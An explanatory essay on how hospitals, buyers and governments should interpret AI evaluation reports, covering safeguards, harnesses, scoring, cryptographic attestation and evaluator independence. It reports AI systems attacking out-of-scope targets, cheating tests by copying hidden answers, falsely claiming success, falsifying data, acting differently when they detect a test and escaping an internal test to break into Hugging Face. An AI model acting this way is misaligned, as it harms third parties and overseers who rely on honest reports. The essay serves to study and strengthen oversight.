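Evaluators often test a model before its release, and developers keep changing it afterwards. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, worked with a "near-final, representative version" of Astra. OpenAI also warns that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched, so the same model name can have two different scores.

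Safeguards usually matter more than small version changes. Customers use a model together with classifiers (separate programs that block dangerous requests), standing instructions and monitoring, but evaluators often test the model with some of these removed. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, explain that an evaluator who wants to know the most a model could do on a harmful task needs a version that doesn't refuse, and that comparing the versions with and without safeguards shows how well the safeguards work.

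The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release Astra with its cyber classifiers off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model completed a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people install, in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. A government that worries about someone stealing the model can use this result fairly directly. A company that will use the public product can't treat 29.2% as its own risk, because OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block such attacks. It can't assume that its risk is zero either, because the test doesn't show how many attacks the classifiers would have caught.

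Instructions can also work as a safeguard. In one set of AISI's runs, Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 cases (12%) when the task description left open whether the internet was in bounds, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when it ruled the internet out more explicitly. The 29.2% figure comes from a different set of runs, so anyone quoting it or the 12% should first find out what differed between the two. OpenAI also tested its models on simulated office work, with and without a policy telling them when to ask the user for approval. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase, in 18.8% of cases without the policy and 8.0% with it. For Astra the rates were 3.4% and 3.0%. A firm that writes its own instructions for Sol and leaves the policy out should therefore plan for the 18.8% rate, while for Astra including the policy makes little difference overall.

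### The tools around the model

A harness is the software that gives a model its tasks and carries information from one step to the next. The choice of harness can matter a lot on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores for the same model under two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations.

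| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did far better with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. The title of OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) indicates a similar finding for its previous model. Yet many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW did so in its launch coverage, as it acknowledged in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

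ARC Prize treats the harnesses as ways to answer different questions. A buyer choosing between suppliers should look at the Standard score, because every model gets the same minimal set-up. The other column is more useful to a business that has already chosen OpenAI and will use its tools for managing long conversations. The budget matters too, because AISI found that an agent's measured capability changes when it is allowed to use more computing. A buyer who plans to spend a few cents on each task therefore shouldn't rely on a result that cost hundreds of dollars.

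### Users, languages and surroundings

When OpenAI launched Astra, it announced that the model had gone beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases. AISI's 29.2% came from a different test. OpenAI's test appears to be the one in its system card, which gave the model very hard hacking problems and planted two tempting services nearby. AISI simulated an open internet with software projects to attack. OpenAI cautions that a zero on its test is limited evidence about other tasks. Someone who asks only whether Astra stays within its limits could get either answer, depending on which document they read.

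The choice of questions can change a score just as much. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations, Astra scores 95.5 on the Consensus part and 36.6 on the Hard part. A clinic should find out which part is more like its patients' questions before it quotes either score. For many of its safety tests, OpenAI deliberately collects conversations that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. A developer could instead test on easy cases, which would make the product look better than its customers will find it.

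Language is easy to overlook because reports often don't mention it. If the laboratory tested only English records, the hospital has no result for its Polish ones. An average over both languages could hide a serious weakness in the one with fewer records. The hospital should ask for separate figures for each language or run a small test of its own.

A company that wants to know whether an attacker with an AI model could break into its network faces all these differences at once. In late 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network built to be difficult, in every run they completed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the conditions. The models had no safeguards, no human defenders were watching, one of Windows' built-in protections was off, and a configuration mistake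 gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The simulated network was also small and used no cloud services, unlike most real networks.

These conditions suggest that a real break-in would be harder. But AISI thinks that better tools, a bigger budget or a human helper could improve the models' results, and real networks have old, neglected machines that Zero Energy lacked. The company therefore can't estimate its own risk simply by adjusting the result downwards. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) concluded only that organisations should revisit their risk assessments, and warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

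### The scoring rule

METR got three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol from the same test, ranging from about 11 hours to more than 270. They differ so widely partly because the test has few long tasks. The Decoder notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and when METR discarded the attempts in which the model cheated, it had no data left for several of the most informative tasks.

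An outside party can choose between the figures based on how it would use the model's output. A software company that wants working programs should count cheating as failure, because a program that passes by copying hidden answers is useless to its customers. Someone worried about what the model could achieve by any means has more reason to look at the higher figures, although finding a bug in a test is weak evidence that the model could have done the long task properly. METR also believes that prompts and task wording affect how often a model cheats, so neither of them should expect the same rate of cheating in their own work.

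A plain "pass" can be misleading too. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) at the company Centific re-checked passes that benchmarks had already recorded. They ran five AI agents on 108 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks. They checked whether the benchmark's grading program gave the same result when rerun on the saved output, whether they could trace the agent's answer to an actual computation, and whether the agent's closing claim of success matched what had happened. They also repeated 50 of the tasks five times with each agent to see whether the outcomes stayed the same.

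Of the agents' 84 recorded passes on those 50 tasks, 19 (22.6%; 95% confidence interval 15% to 33%) cleared every check. Only 2 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 18 passes did, and 12 of the 18 failed the check for traceable computation. The researchers then applied the same rules to public results from Terminal-Bench, a set of 66 command-line tasks. Of 180 passes there, 76 (42.2%) met the rules, and the most common problem was that an agent that had passed once failed on another attempt.

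Nearly four-fifths of the first group of passes failed the checks, but some of those may have been genuine because the rules are strict. A pass fails if the agent succeeds in only four of five repeats, or if nobody can re-run the grader. Some checks also rely on another model's judgement, although the two that don't are enough to reduce the 84 passes to 34. The repeat test is unstable, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave varying results on 46% of tasks in one round and 25% in another. The checks also miss some fabrication. When the researchers planted correct answers in honest runs, the checks caught 36 of 38 that had no computation behind them, but only 2 of 45 that the agent's code had written out.

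Outside parties may not need every check. Stability matters most for a business that will run each task once and act on the result. In one round of repeats, Sonnet passed 24 tasks at least once, but only 12 of them every time. A user who can easily verify an answer may not care how the agent arrived at it. Both the business and the user can ask the evaluator how often it repeated the test and whether anyone read the agent's working.

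### Date and pass mark

GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR evaluated in June 2026, failed Zero Energy on every attempt. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that September, broke in every time it finished a run. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would manage it, and the NCSC now advises organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated. Claims about what AI in general can't do go out of date quickly, while a claim about one fixed version of a product lasts longer if the supplier doesn't change the product and the customer doesn't change how they use it.

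A report can also change after publication, so it is worth looking for a change log before relying on one. OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench scores 19 days after publishing them because it had configured the test wrongly. Anyone who had already copied the original scores into a purchasing document had the wrong figures.

Pass marks are often lower than readers assume. METR's time horizon is based on tasks that a model completes only half the time, so a business that can tolerate 1 failure in 20 has to look at much shorter tasks. Other pass marks concern a different danger from the one the reader is worried about. For example, METR's view that Sol did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement is not evidence that Sol can be trusted to summarise medical records.

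### Models that behave differently when tested

All these comparisons assume that a model acts the same way in a test as in use. But recent models often write in their reasoning that they may be in a test. Apollo Research found this in 50.6% of its samples from Astra at maximum reasoning effort. In one of Apollo's tests, a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo thinks that low rates like Astra's are not substantial evidence about the model either way, because Astra so often showed awareness of the test and Apollo had only three days to examine it.

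A model will do worse in use than in the test if it behaves well because it expects to be graded, but it may do better if it behaves recklessly because its surroundings seem fake. The second possibility could explain some of AISI's 29.2%, and AISI named it as the main limitation of the result. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because in earlier incidents models from other developers went out of bounds after wrongly describing parts of their real surroundings as simulated.

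Evaluators can reduce the problem by making tests more like real work. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its own staff had given to AI agents and had Astra and Sol each redo the final step with simulated tools. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Its reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, so the imitation wasn't perfect. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model's reasoning showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags.

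That makes the comparison between the two models more convincing, but it can't rule out suspicions that a model never writes down. OpenAI also found that Astra has more control than Sol over what appears in its written reasoning. When a claim is about how a model behaves and not just what it can do, an outside party should therefore give extra weight to evidence from actual use, including a trial in its own offices.

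### How much evidence is enough

Two parties can need the same claim and still reasonably disagree about whether a report establishes it. The philosopher Richard Rudner explained why in the 1953 paper *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so anyone who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner said that we would want far stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk.

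Richard Jeffrey objected that scientists don't have to accept hypotheses at all. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do. Rudner had already considered this objection, and answered that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted that the probability is correct. Jeffrey's suggestion is still a good one for evaluators. It gives the laboratory another reason to publish its count of omissions as well as its verdict, since readers can then apply their own standards.

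In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas showed that scientists also make such decisions earlier, when they classify their evidence. Pathologists who examined the same rat liver slides from a study of the chemical dioxin disagreed about which ones showed cancer. Whoever classifies the borderline slides has to choose between more false alarms, if they call them malignant, and more missed cancers, if they call them benign.

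Evaluators of AI also choose which kind of error to risk. Sediqin and colleagues clear an agent unless a majority of the judging model's three votes go against it, because they would "rather miss a cheat than accuse an honest run". This is reasonable for researchers who publish accusations about named products. A bank that intends to rely on an agent's figures might prefer the opposite rule, but it could apply it only if the researchers publish the doubtful cases.

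How sure you need to be that a system meets a claim depends on what you would lose by being wrong. Let p be the probability that the system does *not* meet the claim, A the loss from using it in that case, and R the loss from rejecting a system that does meet it. Using the system makes sense when p × A is smaller than (1 − p) × R, that is, when p is below R / (A + R). If the two losses are equal, p has to be below 50%. If A is 99 times R, p has to be below 1%. A report that leaves a 5% chance that the system doesn't meet the claim is therefore enough in the first case but not in the second.

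The number of times a party will use the system also matters. Suppose an evaluator runs 300 trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the trials can't show that.

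A failure rate of 1% means an average of one failure every two months for a small firm that runs 50 tasks a month, and someone in the office may well catch it. A platform that runs a million tasks a day would have 10,000 failures a day at the same rate. To bring its upper bound down to one failure a day, the platform would need about three million trials without a failure.

The calculation only works if the trials resemble a random sample of the tasks the party will run. Apollo's researchers saw no false labels in 20,000 runs in which the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do. The upper bound on the rate of false labels is about 0.015%, but only for that simulated task and prompt. More trials of the same task would lower the bound without making it more relevant to the party's own tasks.

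### Whether the system in use is the one tested

Even an evaluation that matches the hospital's question is no help if the supplier delivers a different version from the one tested. Bucknall and colleagues point out that developers may be tempted to swap versions, because the one that does best in an evaluation may not be the one that sells best. They suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier, which would distinguish it from the others without revealing how it works. The hospital can ask the laboratory which identifier it tested, and require the supplier by contract to deliver that version and announce any change.

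However, an identifier is only a label that the developer attaches. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file, is harder to misuse because in practice any change to the file produces a different code. Someone who has downloaded a model can calculate its hash and compare it with the one in the report, but most customers use the model over the internet and don't have the file.

Secure hardware offers a way around this. *A Standard for Claiming Transparency and Falsifiability* (Laurie, Santoro and colleagues, 2026), a draft by Google engineers, describes a trusted execution environment as an isolated part of a computer that outsiders can't read or alter, even if they own the code and data inside it. The hardware can also produce signed evidence of what it is running. A verifier checks this evidence, and the "relying party", here the outside party, uses the result to decide whether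 to trust the system.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues applied this idea to AI testing in *Attestable Audits* (2025) and built a prototype that tested a Llama 3.1 model. In such a scheme, the developer and the evaluator first agree on a test program. The developer sends in the encrypted model, the evaluator sends in the encrypted questions, and each releases its key only after the hardware proves it is running the agreed program. The program then runs the test and issues a signed record containing the score and the hashes of the model, the questions and the program. When a customer later uses the model inside similar hardware, the customer's software can check that the model's hash matches the one in the record. Neither side reveals what it sent in, so the questions stay out of the developer's training data.

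The secure mode slows computation only modestly. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), Zhu, Yin and colleagues ran language models on Nvidia's chips with the mode on and off. The slowdown was below 7% for most typical requests and close to zero for large models and long texts. The customer still has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have extracted secret signing keys from earlier hardware of this type, which would let an attacker forge the evidence.

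A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics, rather than trust in a chip, to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. South, Camuto and colleagues apply this method to AI evaluations in *Verifiable Evaluations of Machine Learning Models Using zkSNARKs* (2024). The developer publishes a hash of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, but keeps the weights secret. It runs the model on a public set of test questions and produces a proof that each answer came from the weights with that hash. It then combines the proofs with the score, and anyone can check the result without seeing the model. A customer can later demand a proof that an answer it received came from the same weights.

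This takes far more computation. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang reported proving one run of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. At 15 minutes each, proofs for the 300 trials above would take 75 hours, even for a small model that handles one piece of text per trial. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens (the word fragments that models process). For long agent tasks on the largest models, secure hardware is more realistic.

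### What such a proof leaves open

Either method can show that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test, but not that the test was good. If METR had run GPT-5.6 Sol inside secure hardware, the signed record would have been just as valid for the tasks on which the model copied hidden answers. OpenAI could have obtained a valid proof of the HealthBench scores that it later had to correct, because the hardware would have accurately recorded a wrongly configured test. A proof also can't show whether the model behaved well only because it was being tested, or whether the developer ran other tests without publishing the results.

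A matching hash may cover less than the customer thinks. If the record identifies only the weights, the supplier can change the instructions, the classifiers or the harness and the hash will still match. The results above show how much those can matter. Records also need an expiry date. Laurie and colleagues would require one in their format and have verifiers reject expired records, because someone could otherwise use an old, validly signed record to hide a current fault.

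Keeping the test questions secret stops developers from training on them, but it also stops readers from comparing the questions with their own needs, so the evaluator has to publish examples or at least a detailed description. Without that, the hospital could have cryptographic proof that the software left out an allergy in only 2 of 4,000 summaries and still not know whether any of the summarized records came from an emergency department.

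## Judging the evaluator's independence and access

Even if the laboratory tested version 3.2 on emergency records in both languages, as the hospital needs, the results depend on decisions the hospital can't inspect. The laboratory had to decide whether "mother allergic to penicillin" counted as a recorded allergy, and whether a summary that said only "see allergy notes" had left the allergy out. A laboratory that wants more work from the company may settle such cases in the company's favour, and one that saw only the records the company sent may have seen few hard cases. The hospital therefore has to judge the laboratory as well as the result, and it can start with the contract.

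### Who chooses and who pays

When outside auditors check things such as company accounts or food safety, the audited firm usually picks the auditor, pays it and receives its report. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that changed this arrangement for some firms and not for others.

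Since 1996, Gujarat has required many of its most polluting industrial plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired an auditor, who had to visit three times a year, measure the pollutants in its waste water and chimney smoke, and report to the plant and the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

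The study covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. Under the new system, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

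Late in the experiment, the colleges also back-checked plants under the old system. They found about 56% of readings within the legal limits, while the auditors had reported about 85%. If the back-checks were right, at least a third of the passes that auditors reported were false. Many auditors seem to have picked figures just under the limit, which were unlikely to attract attention. For dust in boiler smoke, they reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the back-checks found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit.

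Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report a false pass. By the same calculation, at least one in twelve of their passes was still false. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported higher pollution at plants that had not chosen or paid them, so the improvement didn't come from more honest firms joining the new system.

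The plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly rose. Part of the effect comes from a few plants with extreme readings. When the researchers cap those readings, the effect shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14, though they give reasons for thinking the readings were genuine. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, the regulator made random assignment of auditors part of its rules in 2015.

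### What carries over to AI

The firms that worked under both systems had the same staff, training and certificates at every plant, but they reported differently depending on who had hired them. For the hospital, this means that a good reputation is weaker evidence than it seems when the company under test chooses and pays the evaluator. The low price of the old audits was also a warning sign, which outsiders could have noticed without measuring any pollution. Similarly, if an evaluator spent three days on a question that needs three months, a reader can be suspicious of the answer without understanding the method.

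The size of the effect doesn't carry over to AI evaluations, and Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors. Pollution has a legal limit, while most AI risks have no agreed limit. A second team can repeat a pollution reading at the same pipe with the same equipment, but it needs the developer's permission to repeat an AI test, and by then the developer may have changed the model. Random assignment also requires a supply of interchangeable evaluators. CNBC (2026) reports that METR, one of the best-known evaluators, has fewer than 50 full-time staff.

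We also can't be sure which part of the new system improved the audits, because the researchers introduced its first three parts together. Reported pollution rose sharply when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. Even with a central fund, plants that can choose their auditors can pick a lenient one, and without back-checks a plant can still bribe the auditor it gets. Central funding alone might therefore do little for AI evaluations.

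The plants also had a reason to respond to honest audits. In the year before the study, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to roughly a tenth of them. An honest report on an AI developer may change nothing unless customers, insurers or officials act on it.

### Who pays AI evaluators

In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary document at the White House that included a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". No uniform rules define what makes an evaluator independent, and the arrangements so far differ a great deal. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a power imbalance between small evaluators and the companies they assess.

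METR, a nonprofit, took no payment from OpenAI for its report on a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents got out of an internal cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. METR also assessed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 without payment. According to CNBC, METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million over six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024.

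METR therefore doesn't share the Gujarat auditors' main motive for flattering a client, but it can't do this work unless the companies give it access. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that being unpaid is only part of independence. An auditor will also wonder what happens to its business after an unfavourable report, and even a nonprofit that charges nothing can be refused access the next time.

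Donors may have opinions as well. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and many of whose members worry about AI catastrophes. If such ties bias an evaluator at all, they probably lead it to overstate danger, while commercial ties push it to understate danger. A reader should therefore be more sceptical of a result that favours the evaluator's interests than of the opposite result. A Gujarat auditor had good reason to invent a pass but very little reason to invent a failure, so even under the old system, the regulator could take a reported failure seriously.

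Anthropic made a different arrangement with Accenture, a large consulting firm that is its first "embedded" evaluator, whose staff work within Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, and Anthropic pays for it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, under a partnership they announced in December 2025. Accenture may therefore have more to lose than an evaluation fee if it falls out with Anthropic.

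### The evaluators' open letter

*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* is an open letter with more than 100 signatories, published on 18 September 2026 by the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. The signatories want every leading developer to embed evaluators, but only under certain conditions. Their conditions on financial independence are that a frontier AI company should not own or govern the evaluator, that the two should have no other significant commercial business with each other, and that no payment should depend on what the evaluator finds.

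These conditions allow an ordinary fee. By the letter's standard, Anthropic may pay Accenture, but their joint business group is a problem if it is significant. This distinction seems sensible because an evaluator can collect a fee set in advance whatever it reports, as the auditors did in the first year of Gujarat's new system, but it can't protect a continuing partnership that way.

The letter's other conditions mainly concern how evaluators work once they are inside the developer. A developer should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree. It should give them the access its own highly privileged employees have, including private conversations with staff, and keep non-disclosure agreements narrow. It should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and their funding should be secure enough that such conclusions don't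 end it.

The signatories want conditions like these standardised and enforced, and cite the terms of the AEF-1 standard as an example. They point to its early adoption in METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, in a mental-health evaluation by the research nonprofit Transluce, and in the principles of SecureBio, which also evaluates AI. An outside party reading a report that mentions AEF-1 should still look for details such as who owned the evaluator, what else it sold to the developer and who had final approval of the text.

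The signatories have interests too. They signed as individuals, but some work for METR, Transluce, Vals AI and other evaluators that could compete with Accenture for this work, which is a reason to check their argument rather than trust it. The Gujarat results support the general worry behind the condition on commercial ties, and the Gujarat researchers had no stake in AI.

### The companies' side

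Anthropic acknowledges the difficulty, but says it is paying Accenture directly because the work is important and urgent and no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation. It thinks the money should come from governments or a pooled fund in the long run. It is also discussing trials in which METR and other nonprofits would use their own money. OpenAI says it is finalising contracts with outside safety assessors and has committed to embedding them.

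Urgency is a fair reason to pay an evaluator, since a nonprofit with fewer than 50 staff can't place a team in every large developer. Hiring a big firm also has an advantage. Accenture has many other clients, so losing Anthropic would probably hurt it less than losing a developer would hurt a small evaluator that works with only a few. Neither point explains why the first embedded evaluator had to be an existing business partner. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system of assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Anthropic would benefit from a partner's favourable report even if nobody else did.

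The companies have stronger arguments for restricting access. Even someone who can only send questions to a model and read its answers may be able to recover some of its training data or train an imitation of it. Access to the model's inner workings or to company records exposes more, and those records may include customers' private data. The open letter allows for this by exempting sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

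### Four levels of assurance

An evaluator with no ties to the developer can still be wrong if it saw only what the developer chose to show it. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit can support.

| Level | What the auditor works from | What it can conclude | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information the company provides | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Yes, it matches the best current practice |
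| AAL-2 | More non-public information, with less reliance on the company's statements | More about risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Still fewer untested assumptions, across the company's systems and processes | The company's risks as a whole, with greater confidence | No |
| AAL-4 | Enough to test whether the company is deceiving the auditor | That the company has not deceived it in any way that matters | No |

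The non-public information may include the inside of the model, records of how the company trained it and used its computers, minutes of safety decisions, and interviews with staff. Brundage and colleagues suggest ways to protect secrets, such as showing certain material to only some of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They recommend AAL-1 as the starting point for frontier AI in general. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI and would benefit from more demand for audits, but the scale also makes current audits look modest, which does little to promote them.

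If they are right, no auditor of a leading developer can yet assure an outside party that the developer didn't deceive the auditor. An AAL-1 audit of a model relies partly on the developer's word that it supplied the right model and described it honestly. This may be enough for the hospital, which can watch the software at work and sue the supplier. It is much less satisfactory for a government that wants to know whether a developer could stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing its most dangerous model.

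### When more access helps

More access does not always produce a better audit. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated audits by training small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied how far into the model each network could look, how many queries it could make and how large it was, then measured how well it did on three tasks.

The first task was to estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people. More queries and a larger auditing network helped the auditor more than looking inside the model. The second task was to detect whether a developer had answered a query honestly or substituted the model's response to some other input, and looking inside the model was decisive. The third task was to spot lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Looking at some of the model's internal layers helped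 a lot, but looking at more of them added little and did not always help with kinds of lie that the auditor had not met in training.

The results are only a rough guide, because the first two tasks used small models that the researchers had built themselves, and a cleverer method might do better with the same access. They suggest that the hospital should match the access to its question. The omission rate is an average over many records, similar to the gap between two groups in the first task, so another 4,000 records would help the hospital more than a laboratory that can inspect the model's internal layers. Access to those layers would matter more if the hospital suspected the company of sending the laboratory fake outputs.

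They also matter more if the model might mislead the evaluator. Apollo Research (2026) argues that external evaluators need deeper access, including to the model's internals, because a deceptive model may recognise a test. Apollo would benefit from that access, but Goyal and colleagues mention an experiment by other researchers that supports the argument. Teams competed to find a model's hidden objective. The team that had the model's weights and training data found it, and the team that could only send queries did not.

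Evaluators also learn from employees, who may know which results worried their colleagues. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people who, it said, had broken its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni has said that former colleagues are now afraid to speak to third parties. An outsider can't settle the dispute, but a right to interview staff is less useful if they think they could lose their jobs for being candid.

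### Risks that a test of the final model misses

Many published evaluations cover one model shortly before or after its release. They can miss dangers like the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during an internal test and involved no product that customers could use. OpenAI later found that its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure was more than 100 times lower when they ran with the public ChatGPT set-up. An evaluator who had tested only that set-up would have badly underestimated the danger to Hugging Face.

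Brundage and colleagues define an abstraction error as examining one part of an organisation and drawing a conclusion about the whole. They attribute risk to how a company's digital systems, computing hardware and decision-making interact. A model that refuses every dangerous request is still dangerous if thieves can copy its weights and remove its safeguards. Before any customer sees a model, a company can also use it for months in its own research, perhaps with fewer restrictions and more access to important computers.

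A test at the end of training also shows little about how the model came to behave as it does. Suppose a model deceives its testers halfway through training, and the developer trains it until the deception stops. The model may have learned to be honest, or only to avoid deception that the testers can detect. Either way, it would pass the final test. An evaluator who had followed the training would at least know about the earlier deception and that the change needed explaining. METR proposes investigating incidents by reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour.

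How much of this an outside party needs depends on how the developer could harm it. The hospital's risk comes mostly from the product, so a good test of the final version covers most of it. The hospital should also ask a question or two about the company, such as who can read the patient records it uploads. An insurer that covers the developer, or a business whose computers the developer's agents could reach, faces risks from the whole company and can't rely on a test of the final model.

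### Access is not yet evidence

Developers have begun to advertise the access they grant, but an announcement that evaluators are "inside the building" is not a finding. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) distinguishes the two in its title and raises the question of how to ensure that the results of this access are useful. Access only lets an evaluator collect evidence. The evaluator still has to decide what to look for, use methods that would reveal a problem if there were one, and report what it found.

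In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) recommends asking what the researchers actually measured and which claims that supports, two questions she learned to ask about scientific papers as a student. In her example, researchers find less of a protein in treated cells and conclude that the treatment suppresses its production. But they measured only the amount in the cells, which would also fall if the treatment made the protein break down faster.

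The same questions apply to embedded evaluators. If a team spends three months at a developer and reports that it "saw no cause for concern", readers can conclude very little until they know what the team examined. It might have read every record of the model's misbehaviour, or it might have only attended meetings. A long stay also doesn't broaden the scope of a finding. METR's assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 concerned whether the model could speed up AI research, and METR warns that its summary does not assess whether the model follows its intended goals.

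### Questions to ask of public documents

An outside party can answer much of this from public sources. Evaluators' reports and developers' announcements often describe the arrangement, American nonprofits file accounts with the tax authorities, and companies tend to publicise their partnerships. In older professions, people can also check who supervises the expert. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* recommends similar oversight for AI, including published ethical standards, public registers of members, complaints procedures and published disciplinary outcomes. Few AI evaluators can name a supervisory body that does all this, so for now the last question below will often get a weak answer.

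| Question | Signs of a weak answer |
|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluator, and who can replace it? | The report calls the evaluator "independent" without naming who selected it |
| Who paid, and could the payment depend on the findings? | "No conflicts of interest", with no sources of money |
| What other business do the evaluator and the developer have together? | The news mentions a partnership and the report does not |
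| What did the evaluator see, and for how long? | "Extensive access", with no versions, documents or dates |
| Which important facts did it check for itself? | The main figures come from the developer, and the report doesn't say how anyone checked them |
| Did it examine training and use inside the company? | It tested one finished model but draws conclusions about the developer's safety |
| Who can discipline the evaluator for bad work? | No published standards and nowhere to complain |

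A weak answer doesn't show that the result is false. The evaluator may have left out details because its client already knew them, and the hospital can email the evaluator to ask. The hospital shouldn't add up scores for the answers, though, because strong independence can't make up for poor access. A laboratory that saw only a sales demonstration can't know how often the software omits an allergy, even if it has never taken the company's money. If a laboratory read every file but sells the software jointly with the company, it may well know, but the hospital has less reason to believe a favorable report from it. In either case, the hospital would do better to run the software on a few hundred of its own old records and have a pharmacist check the summaries.

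## Allowing for results that were never published

Suppose the laboratory does well on all these questions. It took an ordinary fee, saw what it needed and counted 2 omissions in 4,000 summaries. The hospital still doesn't know whether the company hired three other laboratories, which each tested a different set of 4,000 records and found 15, 22 and 30 omissions. If the company withheld those reports, everything in the report it forwarded would still be true, and the laboratory that wrote it might not know about the others. But the hospital would believe the rate was 1 omission in 2,000 summaries, when the four tests together found about 1 in 230.

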